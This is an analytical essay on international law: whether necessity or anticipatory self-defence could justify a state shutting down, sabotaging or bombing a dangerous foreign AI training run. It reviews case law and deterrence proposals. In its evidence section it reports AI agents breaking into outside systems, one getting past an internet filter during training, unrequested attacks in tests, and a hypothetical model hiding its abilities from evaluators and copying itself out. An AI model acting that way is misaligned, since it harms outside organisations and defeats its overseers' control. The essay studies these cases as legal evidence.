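# Necessity and anticipatory self-defence as legal grounds for stopping dangerous AI training abroad

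## Which acts need a justification, and what the two pleas are

A state may plead necessity or anticipatory self-defence to defend conduct that international law would otherwise forbid. A state that pleads necessity claims it had to break an obligation to save an essential interest, its own or the international community's, from a grave and imminent peril. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that codifies international law, set out the conditions in Article 25 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Self-defence rests on Article 51 of the UN Charter. Anticipatory self-defence is a disputed extension of that right to an armed attack that is imminent but has not begun. Lawyers usually state its limits in words that Daniel Webster, then US Secretary of State, wrote in the 1840s about a British raid on the steamer Caroline.

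Since 2023 several writers on artificial intelligence have proposed that states should stand ready to halt one another's most dangerous projects, by sabotage or even by bombing. The target is usually a training run, the computation that produces a new model over weeks or months on thousands of AI chips. These writers fear that such runs will lead to superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and that its makers will lose control of it or its owners will use it to dominate everyone else. No state is known to have pleaded necessity or anticipatory self-defence over an AI project, so a lawyer advising on one would have to reason from cases on other subjects, such as a dam on the Danube and a reactor outside Baghdad.

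### Three ways to stop a run

Suppose a company in State B is 60 days into a 120-day training run. State A's intelligence agencies put the chance that people will lose control of the resulting system at one in ten, and other experts dispute the estimate. State A can trigger the remote shut-off built into the chips, corrupt the run through a cyber operation, or bomb the building. The numbers are invented.

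An act needs a justification only if it breaks a rule. Unless it had promised not to, State A could protest or stop selling chips to State B's companies without needing a justification.

The shutdown command is the mildest of State A's options, since nobody dies and the chips may work again the next day, but it probably still breaches a legal obligation. If State A had promised in a trade or technology agreement to leave exported chips in working order, the command would breach that treaty, and this would be the easiest breach in the example to show. Without a treaty, State B would turn to the rule of non-intervention, which bars one state from coercing another on matters the other is free to decide. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, counted the choice of an economic system among those matters in its 1986 judgment between Nicaragua and the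 United States. No general treaty forbids a company to train a large model, so State B would say that whether to allow the training was its own choice. It would add that State A had violated its sovereignty by disabling machines on its territory. Britain denies that a separate rule of sovereignty covers cyber operations short of intervention, while France says that one does. If a private chipmaker sent the command on State A's instructions, the act would still be State A's.

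The same complaints apply more strongly to corrupting the run, because State A's agents would have entered State B's networks and spoiled a company's work. If the operation also wrecked hardware, it might amount to a use of force, though states have not agreed on the threshold.

Bombing a building in State B clearly needs a justification. Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids states to use force, or threaten it, against another state's territory or political independence. The ban applies even though a private company owns the building. The bombing would very likely also be an armed attack, the graver form of force that would allow State B to use force in self-defence.

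### An excuse and a right

Necessity is an excuse, so State A would admit that its act broke a rule and ask to escape responsibility because of the peril. In 1997 the ICJ considered Hungary's plea of necessity for abandoning a system of Danube dams that it had agreed by treaty to build with Czechoslovakia. The court said that a successful plea would relieve Hungary of responsibility for the breach, but would not mean that Hungary had kept to the treaty or that the treaty had ceased to bind it. The obligation therefore applies again once the peril passes. The Commission's articles leave open whether the state must pay for the material loss it caused.

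Necessity can apply even if State B has done nothing wrong. When the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the oil, and its justification did not depend on any wrongdoing by Liberia, where the owners had registered the ship. The Commission later cited the episode as an example of necessity. Because the act may harm an innocent state, the conditions are strict. The act must be the only way to protect the interest, it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community, and the state relying on the plea must not have contributed to the danger. Necessity also cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart, even by agreement, which makes it a doubtful defence for bombing.

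Self-defence is a right. Article 51 preserves it "if an armed attack occurs", and a state that exercises it lawfully does not breach Article 2(4). That state owes the attacker no compensation, it may ask allies to join in, and the attacker may not lawfully resist. The response must be necessary and proportionate to the attack, but "necessary" here is a limit on defensive force, separate from the plea of necessity. State A can invoke self-defence only against an armed attack, actual or (if one accepts the anticipatory version) imminent. In the example, State B has attacked nobody, and its company may intend no harm.

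The Commission's articles list both pleas as circumstances precluding wrongfulness, which are facts that stop a breach from counting as an internationally wrongful act. The Commission did not sort the list into excuses and justifications, and some scholars would dispute calling necessity an excuse. Whatever the classification, the pleas differ in practice. State A must concede that its conduct would ordinarily be unlawful if it pleads necessity, whereas if it pleads self-defence it must accuse State B of attacking it or being about to.

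Besides these two pleas, State A might rely on countermeasures or authorisation from the UN Security Council. Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful acts, short of force, that an injured state takes to press a wrongdoer back into compliance, so State A would first have to show that State B had broken an obligation owed to it. The Security Council can authorise force against a threat to the peace, but any of its five permanent members can veto the resolution.

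### Who must prove what

If the dispute reached a court, State B would have to prove that the shutdown, corruption or bombing happened and that State A was behind it. That is easy for a bombing, but it may be impossible when all State B can see is a failed training run. If State A keeps its involvement hidden, it never has to plead a justification.

Once State B had proved its part, or State A had admitted it, the burden would shift to State A. Under the Commission's commentary, a state that wants to avoid responsibility must justify or excuse its conduct. The ICJ took the same approach to self-defence in the Oil Platforms case (2003). American forces had destroyed Iranian oil platforms in the Gulf in 1987 and 1988, and the United States said it was responding to a missile strike on a tanker and the mining of a warship. The court required the United States to prove that Iran had carried out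 those attacks. The evidence was inconclusive, so the self-defence claim failed.

State B, likewise, would not have to prove that its company's run was safe. State A would have to prove whatever its plea depends on, and an estimate of one in ten that other experts reject is weak evidence. It would need the material behind the estimate, such as test results or leaked documents, which intelligence agencies are reluctant to make public. In the Corfu Channel case (1949), which arose from mines in Albanian waters, the ICJ allowed a more liberal use of circumstantial evidence where the other state has exclusive control of the territory in question, but the inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. Such evidence might well establish that the run was taking place and how large it was. It would do much less to establish how the finished system would behave, which is what the experts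 disagree about.

Most such disputes never reach the ICJ, which can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. A state that acts in self-defence must report to the Security Council at once, and in practice other governments judge whether the act was justified, as when the Council condemned Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor.

### Proposals to sabotage or strike

The idea reached a wide public in 2023, when Eliezer Yudkowsky called in TIME for an international moratorium on frontier AI development. Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that works on AI risk. According to the summary in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he wanted the signatories to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement violated it. The legal difficulty is that a treaty binds only the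 states that join it, so an agreement among some states cannot remove the protection that Article 2(4) gives to the rest. MIRI has since drafted a treaty that would permit pre-emptive action.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, turned the idea into a theory of deterrence. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In September, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restated the reasoning in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. A state with sole access to superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else and might even cancel out its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Its rivals could not rely on a promise not to do so. A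 small lead would most likely become decisive through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people, and that process could also end with nobody in control of the result. The projects are vulnerable because data centres are too large and too hot to bury easily, most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could restrict the supply of chips. Rivals will therefore threaten to sabotage a project that frightens them, and the threat should discourage the project if states manage it well.

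MIRI lays out the scheme's ladder of escalation, which runs from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks, then wider hostilities that reach assets unconnected with AI. State A's options in the example fall on the lower and middle rungs. Threatening the steps on the upper rungs can be unlawful even if no one acts, because Article 2(4) covers threats as well as uses of force, and in a 1996 advisory opinion the ICJ treated a threat as unlawful whenever carrying it out would be.

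Critics mostly attacked the strategy, but several of their objections would come up again in a legal argument. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compared MAIM with nuclear deterrence and found that AI development offers no event as unmistakable as a missile launch. Progress is incremental, and a foreign government may be unable to tell how dangerous each step is. A company can also rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training elsewhere. MIRI adds that developers can restart from the last good version of a model. If the company in State B kept saved copies, a corrupted run on day 60 might delay it by only a few days, and State A would struggle to argue that an operation that merely postponed the peril was the only way to avert it. The scheme, as MIRI describes it, is also circular, because states are to use the threat of sabotage to win inspection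 rights, yet they cannot know when the threat is warranted without inspections.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the coercive act is the bid for total dominance, which other states could consider an act of war, and that sabotage can be a proportionate response. They also expect norms to adapt as governments understand the stakes.

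They cite no rule of international law for any of this, and the scheme they describe fits Article 51 badly. States would disrupt projects that they perceived as imminent threats, "not in response to an attack", which would require at least anticipatory self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja also note that most projections allow months or years for a recursion to produce superintelligence. A strike against a danger that far off looks more like preventive self-defence, the use of force against a threat that is not yet imminent. The phrase "act of war" does not help either, because the Charter's term is "armed attack" and building a powerful system is not obviously one. Custom can change with what states do and accept as law, but a state that acts before it has changed cannot rely on a forecast that it will. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments currently see AI training as normal and missile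 strikes on data centres as unacceptable, and Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation.

The argument about losing control is legally stronger. A system that escaped its makers would threaten allies and rivals alike, even if no one had hostile intent, and necessity exists for that kind of danger. The argument from dominance depends on there being an aggressor, so it fits self-defence better. A government that relied on both arguments at once would have to explain whether it feared State B's use of the system or State B's loss of control over it.

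Some people who take the danger of an AI race seriously don't want sabotage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND proposal by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), would deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, so that attackers have less to gain.

The most discussed recent text is *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In it, Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, considers how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at human level across a wide variety of tasks, would affect rivalry between the United States and China. In the passages that TechRadar quotes, he describes sabotage by infiltration or cyber operation, suggests that a cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and lists strikes with missiles and bombs as the final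 and most dangerous option. His formal recommendation is that the United States conduct a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene. TechRadar's headline, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, makes the report sound like a call to attack. TechRadar also has him suggesting that AGI is inevitable, but he expressly declines to judge whether it will arrive and only assumes it for the analysis.

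The executive summary mentions neither strikes nor law. Stokes does argue that China's alleged record of stealing American intellectual property would justify stealing Chinese AGI technology "legally and normatively". This resembles a countermeasure, though countermeasures are meant to make a wrongdoer comply, not to retaliate. At an online event in early September, he said that American agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme action. He was talking about policy, but a state that carries the burden of proof would face the same task. That would probably be hard, because he accepts in his report that the emergence of AGI may be neither discrete nor observable. He also denies that building AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance, which removes much of the basis on which Hendrycks and Khoja call sabotage self-defence.

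Chinese commentators responded quickly. *Military strikes on China’s data centers*, an editorial in the state-run Global Times, likened talk of force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism and warned that any country's power grid or chip plant could be the next "strategic threat". Hu Xijin, the newspaper's former editor, wrote that China should treat such a strike as a declaration of war and retaliate against targets on American soil, according to UDN's *胡錫進：美國若敢做這件事 中國應打擊美國本土目標*. Neither is a statement by the Chinese government, so neither counts as an official legal position that would help shape customary law. Officially, the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and, as CNAS notes, told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

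Data centres have already been attacked for reasons other than dangerous AI training. On 1 March 2026, during a war already under way, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes the attack as a response to the American military operation against Iran. In late November Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened American-owned AI data centres in the region if that military action resumed. IBTimes UK's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres* (2026) reports that he threatened harm to the American economy. He did not claim that AI training at the data centres endangered Iran.

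## Whether AI risk is a grave and imminent peril

State A's plea of necessity has to start from Article 25(1)(a) of the Commission's articles. A state may plead necessity only if its act was the "only way" to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". Even a state with no other way to act would lose if it could not prove both the interest and the peril.

State A could easily identify an essential interest. The Commission adopted a first draft of the rule in 1980, as Article 33. In its commentary, it declined to limit essential interests to a state's existence and gave the ecological preservation of a state's territory as another example. The 1980 draft covered "an essential interest of the State", but the 2001 text omits "of the State", so State A could invoke the survival of humanity. It could also invoke the survival of its own population, and then it would not have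 to explain its authority to act for everyone else. If its real fear were that State B would dominate it, it could invoke its own independence, although judges might not treat losing a technological lead as losing independence.

A state that feared extinction could easily show that the peril was grave, but smaller harms would need more argument. In the Russian Indemnity arbitration of 1912, the Ottoman Empire blamed its financial troubles for the late payment of a debt to Russia. The tribunal accepted that a threat to a state's existence could weaken a treaty obligation, but it thought it a manifest exaggeration to say that paying six million francs would have imperilled the empire. A state that feared a wave of cyberattacks or a loss of export markets could expect a similar ruling.

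The leading decision on the remaining terms, "imminent" and "peril", is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), in which Hungary pleaded necessity to justify abandoning the Danube dams.

### Hungary and the dams

On 16 September 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty to build a system of dams and locks on the 200 kilometres of the Danube between Bratislava and Budapest. They wanted electricity, easier navigation and flood protection, and they agreed to split the cost equally. A dam at Dunakiliti, in Hungary, would hold back a reservoir of 60 square kilometres. A canal on Czechoslovak territory would carry most of the river from there, past its old bed, to a 720-megawatt power station at Gabčíkovo. A second dam, further downstream at Nagymaros in Hungary, would house a 158-megawatt station. The planners intended to run Gabčíkovo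 in "peak mode", storing water and releasing it through the turbines twice a day, when demand for electricity was highest. The dam at Nagymaros would even out the resulting surges.

Work began in 1978. The two governments slowed it down in 1983, at Hungary's request, and in February 1989 they agreed to speed it up again. In May, after intense criticism at home, Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros. It did the same at Dunakiliti in July and abandoned Nagymaros for good in October. By spring 1989 the builders had finished 90 per cent of the Dunakiliti dam and 85 per cent of the Gabčíkovo dam, but at Nagymaros they had built only some dykes and a coffer-dam, a temporary barrier that would have let them build the permanent dam. Czechoslovakia dammed the Danube on its own side of the border in October 1992. After Czechoslovakia broke up, Hungary and Slovakia agreed to let the ICJ decide who had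 been in the wrong.

Hungary argued that a "state of ecological necessity" had existed in 1989. Around Gabčíkovo, it said, the plan would leave as little as 50 cubic metres of water a second in the old riverbed, lowering the groundwater across the Szigetköz, the wetland on the Hungarian side. Stagnant water in the reservoir would reduce the groundwater's quality over time, and the floodplain's plants and animals would die out. At Nagymaros, silt would build up above the dam. Below it, the river would scour its bed, and the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water would yield less water, and of lower quality. Hungary cited various scientific studies to support these claims.

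Slovakia replied with its own studies. It accepted that ecological problems could have arisen, but said that engineers could have remedied most of them. It added that Hungary had assumed extreme operating conditions, even though the two governments had never agreed how Gabčíkovo would run in peak mode.

The evidence most damaging to Hungary's case came from its own Academy of Sciences. In June 1989 a committee of the academy reported that the risk of building to the original plan was unacceptable. But it also said that Hungary lacked adequate knowledge of the consequences, that nobody could say the harm was certain, and that a trustworthy forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after the Gabčíkovo works were complete.

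### What the court required

The court had "no difficulty" accepting that Hungary's natural environment was an essential interest. It then set a two-part standard for the peril.

The court said that a peril differs from damage because it is a risk. But the peril must be "duly established at the relevant point in time", and "mere apprehension" of a possible one is not enough. Imminence means immediacy or proximity and "goes far beyond the concept of 'possibility'". The relevant time is when the state acts. The judges asked what Hungary could show in 1989, so State A would have to justify its action by what it knew on day 60 of the run, whatever happened afterwards. Its good faith would not be enough, because a state is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions for necessity.

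The other half of the standard helps a state that fears a distant peril. The court allowed that a long-term peril might count as imminent once the evidence shows that its realisation, however far off, is "not thereby any less certain and inevitable". For example, if a buried tank is leaking poison that will certainly reach a city's aquifer in thirty years, the peril could be imminent today. "Inevitable" here has to mean inevitable unless somebody intervenes, since a plea of necessity would be useless if nobody could avert the peril.

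So a state can prove either a danger that is close or one that is distant but certain. Hungary proved neither for any stretch of the river. The dangers above the Nagymaros dam were mostly long-term and, "above all", uncertain. They depended on how much the Gabčíkovo plant ran in peak mode, and the governments had not yet settled the operating rules. The court did not think Hungary had proved that the reservoir would ever become a grave peril, and said that even if it had, the peril would not have been imminent in 1989.

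Below Nagymaros the danger looked more serious and more pressing because Budapest's drinking water was at risk. But dredging for building materials had already deepened that part of the river before 1980, so much of the harm Hungary feared had happened years earlier, and the project could not be its only cause. Hungary could also have protected the water supply in other ways, such as tipping gravel into the river or treating the water.

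The peril around Gabčíkovo was again long-term and uncertain. The damage would have come from slow natural processes whose effects were hard to assess. The judges quoted the academy's call for years of monitoring as a sign that its scientists knew of no "authenticated peril". Hungary also acknowledged that the Danube's water quality had generally improved over the previous twenty years.

The court found against Hungary on the peril, on the alternatives open to it and on its own part in bringing the situation about. Each side had filed what the judges called an impressive amount of scientific material, but the court said it did not need to decide whose science was better, because Hungary's own evidence left the peril uncertain. State A should expect the same treatment. If its experts said that a catastrophe was possible and that they needed more data, a court could reject the plea without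 hearing the other side's experts.

### Uncertainty and precaution

The Commission finished its articles four years after the judgment, and its commentary is somewhat more favourable to a state in Hungary's position. The Commission accepts that in matters such as conservation or the safety of large structures, informed experts will often disagree about whether a peril exists and how grave or imminent it is. The peril has by definition not yet happened, so some uncertainty about the future does not necessarily defeat the plea, provided that the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril.

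That wording can be read in two ways. On the strict reading, which is closer to the judgment, the evidence must show that the harm will occur, and only details such as its date or extent may be uncertain. On the looser reading, the evidence must clearly show a serious risk, but the harm itself may be uncertain.

The commentary's precedents give the looser reading a little support. In 1893 Russia banned seal hunting in an area of the high seas, where it had no authority over foreign ships, because it feared that hunters would wipe out the fur seals. Its foreign minister stressed the "essentially precautionary character" of the ban, and the Commission treats it as a case of necessity. But the hunting season was about to open, and the threat that hunting posed to the seals was well understood. Britain's bombing of the tanker Torrey Canyon fits the strict reading better, since oil was already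 spilling towards the coast.

Some lawyers would go further and use the precautionary principle to lower the bar. Under its best-known version, Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development, states facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that precaution is now a general principle of international law and covers existential risks, including those from AI. They conclude that states have a duty under the human right to life to regulate AI even though scientists disagree about how likely extinction is. They concede that the principle's exact legal contours remain in dispute.

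Druzin and colleagues' argument is about what a state must do to regulate AI. State A would need the much bigger claim that precaution excuses it for breaking an obligation owed to someone else. If they are right, the most direct consequence for the example is that State B should be regulating its company. State A might then accuse State B of a breach, which could be a basis for countermeasures but would not help prove that a peril exists.

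The ICJ has also been unreceptive to the precautionary principle. Hungary relied on it in the Danube case, in a separate argument that environmental law had overtaken the treaty, but that argument failed. In the Pulp Mills case (2010), about a factory on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the court said that a precautionary approach might help in interpreting the two countries' treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof. The better view is that, as the law stands, precaution does not lower the threshold in Article 25. It may still affect how demanding a judge is about evidence when waiting for proof would mean waiting until the damage was irreversible.

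It is debatable how much weight Article 25 deserves. The articles are not a treaty, so they bind states only where they reflect custom, and Sloane, in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity*, doubts that Article 25 does. In 1997 the court called the rule customary and cited no authority except the Commission's draft. The Commission then relied on the court's statement to support its final text, and in 2004 the court again treated the article as custom without examining what states actually do. Sloane calls this "institutional circularity" troubling. He thinks openly weighing the competing interests would work better than the present formula, a view that might seem to help State A. But he also doubts that a general defence of necessity is safe in a legal system without reliable courts and legislatures to police it. The Commission's example of abuse is Germany's invasion of Belgium and Luxembourg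 in 1914, which the German chancellor defended in parliament by saying that necessity knows no law.

### What State A could file in late 2026

A government lawyer would probably begin with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than a hundred experts helped write. The report found that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities that could lead to people losing control of them, but were improving in relevant areas, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely such a loss of control was. It also described an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that waits for firm evidence may leave society exposed, while one that acts early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless. State A could cite these passages to support acting before the evidence is firm, but they would also help State B, because they describe the danger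 as future and disputed.

In a more alarming paper published on 28 September 2026, Bengio, his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and 20 other researchers warned of an "intelligence explosion", in which years of AI progress take place in months or less. The other 20 include senior figures from two leading American developers: Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary by GovAI, the British research organisation that published the paper, explains why the recursion that worries Hendrycks and Khoja could move so fast. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI. Developers can run many copies of an AI system at once, so a system able to do that work could add the equivalent of millions of researchers. These copies would help to build better successors, which would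 speed up the research again.

The paper rests partly on the companies' own figures. Anthropic reported that in August its systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. According to 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, a report for the Korean outlet iNews24, the paper argues that AI could automate most research projects of several months' length within two years, and warns that losing control of such systems could, at the extreme, mean human extinction. Olson (2026) put the paper's point about timing in his headline, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, which State A would certainly quote.

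The paper's signatories would help State A's case, because senior people at the companies have no commercial reason to exaggerate how dangerous their work might become, unless alarm is also good publicity, as sceptics sometimes suggest. But the ICJ gives special weight to admissions that senior officials make against their own state's interest, and a private company's scientists are not officials. The signatories also signed in a personal capacity, as the Greek site InfoCom (2026) reports.

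The wording is a bigger problem. GovAI describes the evidence as "preliminary" and urges heads of government to prepare for "this possibility". Under the judgment, a possibility falls short of a peril. GovAI also names factors that could slow or prevent an explosion, InfoCom reports, such as limited hardware, work that resists automation and diminishing returns to research. And it asks governments for auditors inside the companies, compulsory reporting and contingency plans. Those are sensible requests, but the Hungarian academy also asked for monitoring, which the court took as proof that the scientists did not yet know.

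The developers' findings about their own models are more concrete. On 1 September OpenAI placed its model GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level for hacking ability, the highest in its safety framework, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. Later that month Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported on an early version of Astra with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs the model carried out an attack nobody had asked for, on targets outside its instructions, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model. At the end of September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of an updated Astra that did not reliably stay within its authority in internal tests.

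State A could also cite incidents that happened outside simulations. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. In September, the Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI, reported that an agent in a training run had got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause any other training and testing of its most capable models that involved tool use.

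These incidents prove that agents under test, and at least one in training, have reached systems their makers meant to keep them out of, and a court could not dismiss that as mere apprehension. The September incident matters most for the example, because State B might otherwise argue that a model is harmless until its company releases it. The incidents do not prove that people cannot regain control. METR judged that the agents behind the July attack were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, and in September OpenAI simply stopped the run. If State A pleaded only the risk of further break-ins, its evidence would be strong, but the harm would be far less grave, and spoiling a four-month training run to prevent it would look odd. Experts disagree about the inference from break-ins to the loss of humanity's future.

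All this evidence also concerns American developers and AI in general, whereas State A has to establish a peril from one training run by one company in State B. If State A were the United States, its best evidence would describe the conduct of its own companies, which would raise the awkward question of whether it had contributed to the peril.

### What State B could file in reply

State B would first cite forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American body, surveys experts and "superforecasters", who have strong records of prediction. In results published in June 2026, its panel put the median chance that most panellists will agree AGI exists before 2100 at 80 per cent. If it does arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The definition was demanding, since the system would have to outperform the 90th-percentile professional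 in every mainly non-physical occupation. Even so, a peril whose main precondition is two decades away is not close, and State A would have to show instead that it was certain.

The same institute's forecasts give State A less support on the certainty of the peril. In a tournament it ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Those figures cover every AI project in the world for the rest of the century, whereas State A's figure of one in ten is for a single training run.

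State A can reply that the 2022 estimates predate most of the systems and all of the incidents described above, and that the institute itself said in 2026 that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Other forecasters expect faster progress. In July 2026 the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. Surveys of AI researchers also suggest more danger than the superforecasters' estimates do. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of respondents believed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. But "could" again expresses only possibility, and Druzin and colleagues themselves write that most experts who warn of extinction do not claim it is highly probable.

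Some scientists also doubt the whole trajectory. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. The philosopher Toby Ord, who takes extinction risk seriously, expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results, which is some evidence that the last part of the research process is hard to automate. Two cases are not many, and progress in 2026 has proved plenty of sceptics wrong. But State B only has to persuade the judges that the question is open, not that the sceptics are right.

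Developers' findings would help State B as well. In June Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. State B would argue that a competent industry does exactly this, measuring dangers, setting thresholds and checking whether models have crossed them. State A would reply that companies which failed to keep test agents out of other people's computers should not assess their own models.

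### A disputed one in ten

Does the agencies' disputed estimate amount to an established peril?

On the court's reasoning, a 10 per cent risk would probably not count as a grave and imminent peril. The estimate is likely to be a product of several guesses. Perhaps the agencies think there is a 50 per cent chance that the run yields a system able to automate AI research, a 50 per cent chance that automation then sets off an intelligence explosion, and a 40 per cent chance that the company fails to contain the result, which multiply to 10 per cent. Each step depends on events that have not happened and on choices that people in State B have yet to make, such as whether to let the system do research unsupervised. The dangers upstream of the Nagymaros dam likewise depended on operating rules that nobody had written. If distant perils must be "certain and inevitable", a danger that the agencies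 themselves put at 10 per cent falls far short of the test.

Article 25 requires the peril to be both grave and imminent, and the court said that a state must meet all the conditions for necessity. State A therefore cannot make up for weak proof of imminence by pointing to the gravity of extinction, just as Hungary could not have done so by pointing to the importance of Budapest's drinking water.

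State A's best reply begins with the court's remark that a peril is a kind of risk. If so, a state must establish the risk, and a risk can be well established even when the chance of harm is one in ten. In early 2025 astronomers briefly put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would strike the Earth in 2032 at about 3 per cent. That figure was more than mere apprehension because it came from measured positions and well-tested physics, and the international warning network had already issued a notice when the chance passed 1 per cent. A one in ten chance of a much larger asteroid hitting the planet next month would surely be a grave and imminent peril, even though it would probably miss. On this argument, the court's demand for certainty applies only to distant dangers, so it would not cover a training run that ends in sixty days.

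Hungary's situation also differed because the damage it feared was slow, engineers could have reduced much of it, and Hungary could have kept monitoring while it negotiated. If people lose control of a superintelligent system, there may be no later chance to collect the missing data. A rule that requires proof of that outcome in advance would excuse a state for acting against most dangers, but not against one that cannot be reversed.

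Some would therefore replace certainty with expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. With about eight billion people alive, a one in ten chance of extinction means an expected 800 million deaths, not counting future generations. Few of the emergencies for which states have pleaded necessity approach that. On this view, it makes no sense for the law to excuse Britain for bombing a wrecked tanker to save its beaches but not excuse a state for switching off chips to avoid an expected loss of that size.

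But the method works almost as well with much weaker evidence. A one in a million chance of extinction still gives an expected 8,000 deaths, so any government that could describe a route to extinction could plead necessity against any laboratory it disliked, including one working on vaccines. The calculation also omits the lives the system might save. If it would cure diseases, stopping the run would lead to deaths too, and State B's experts would calculate those just as confidently. Because each state would do the first calculation for itself, a rule that the state concerned is not the sole judge would lose much of its force. Domestic courts can manage a defence that weighs one evil against another because a judge will review the weighing soon afterwards. Sloane worries that international law lacks this safeguard.

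The asteroid example shows that the source of a probability can matter more than its size. Astronomers who disagreed about 2024 YR4 could compare observations, and within days of the estimated risk peaking, new measurements had brought it down to almost nothing. State A has no comparable method for checking its estimate of one in ten, which rests on judgement about a kind of system that nobody has built. Equally informed people arrive at 1 per cent or 30. A court could accept probabilistic perils and still reject this one because the disagreement leaves the risk itself unestablished. But it could not sensibly require unanimity, since the Commission's commentary accepts that informed experts will differ, and a state could otherwise defeat any plea by hiring an expert who disagrees.

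Better evidence about the particular run could change the answer. By day 60 the company in State B would already have a half-trained model that it could test. Suppose its tests showed that the model concealed its abilities from evaluators and tried to copy itself to outside machines. Suppose also that the company's own safety staff had written to their managers that they could not contain the model, and that training was continuing regardless. If State A obtained the results and independent researchers reproduced them, this evidence would come much closer to establishing a peril than any general estimate. It would also come closer to showing that the peril was imminent, because the dangerous behaviour would already be present. Judges might still doubt that extinction would follow, but State A could support its forecast with reproduced test results. Meeting this test of imminence would not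 satisfy the separate, differently worded test for self-defence.

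## The other conditions of necessity: no other way, competing interests, own contribution

Even if the court accepted the test results and agreed that the run was a grave and imminent peril, State A would still have to satisfy the rest of Article 25, starting with the requirement that its act was the only way to protect the interest.

### No other way

Under the Commission's commentary, "only way" has a strict meaning: a state cannot plead necessity if it had another lawful means of protecting itself, even a more expensive or less convenient one. Hungary lost on this point partly because it could have treated Budapest's drinking water, although the ICJ acknowledged that treatment was more expensive.

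The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea also applied the "no other way" condition in the Saiga No. 2 case (1999). The Saiga was a tanker that sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. Guinea arrested it in 1997 under a customs law that it applied up to 250 kilometres from its coast, and argued that untaxed fuel sales were costing it a great deal of revenue. The judges found no evidence of a grave and imminent peril. They added that, however essential the revenue was, extending customs law so far out to sea was not the only means of protecting it.

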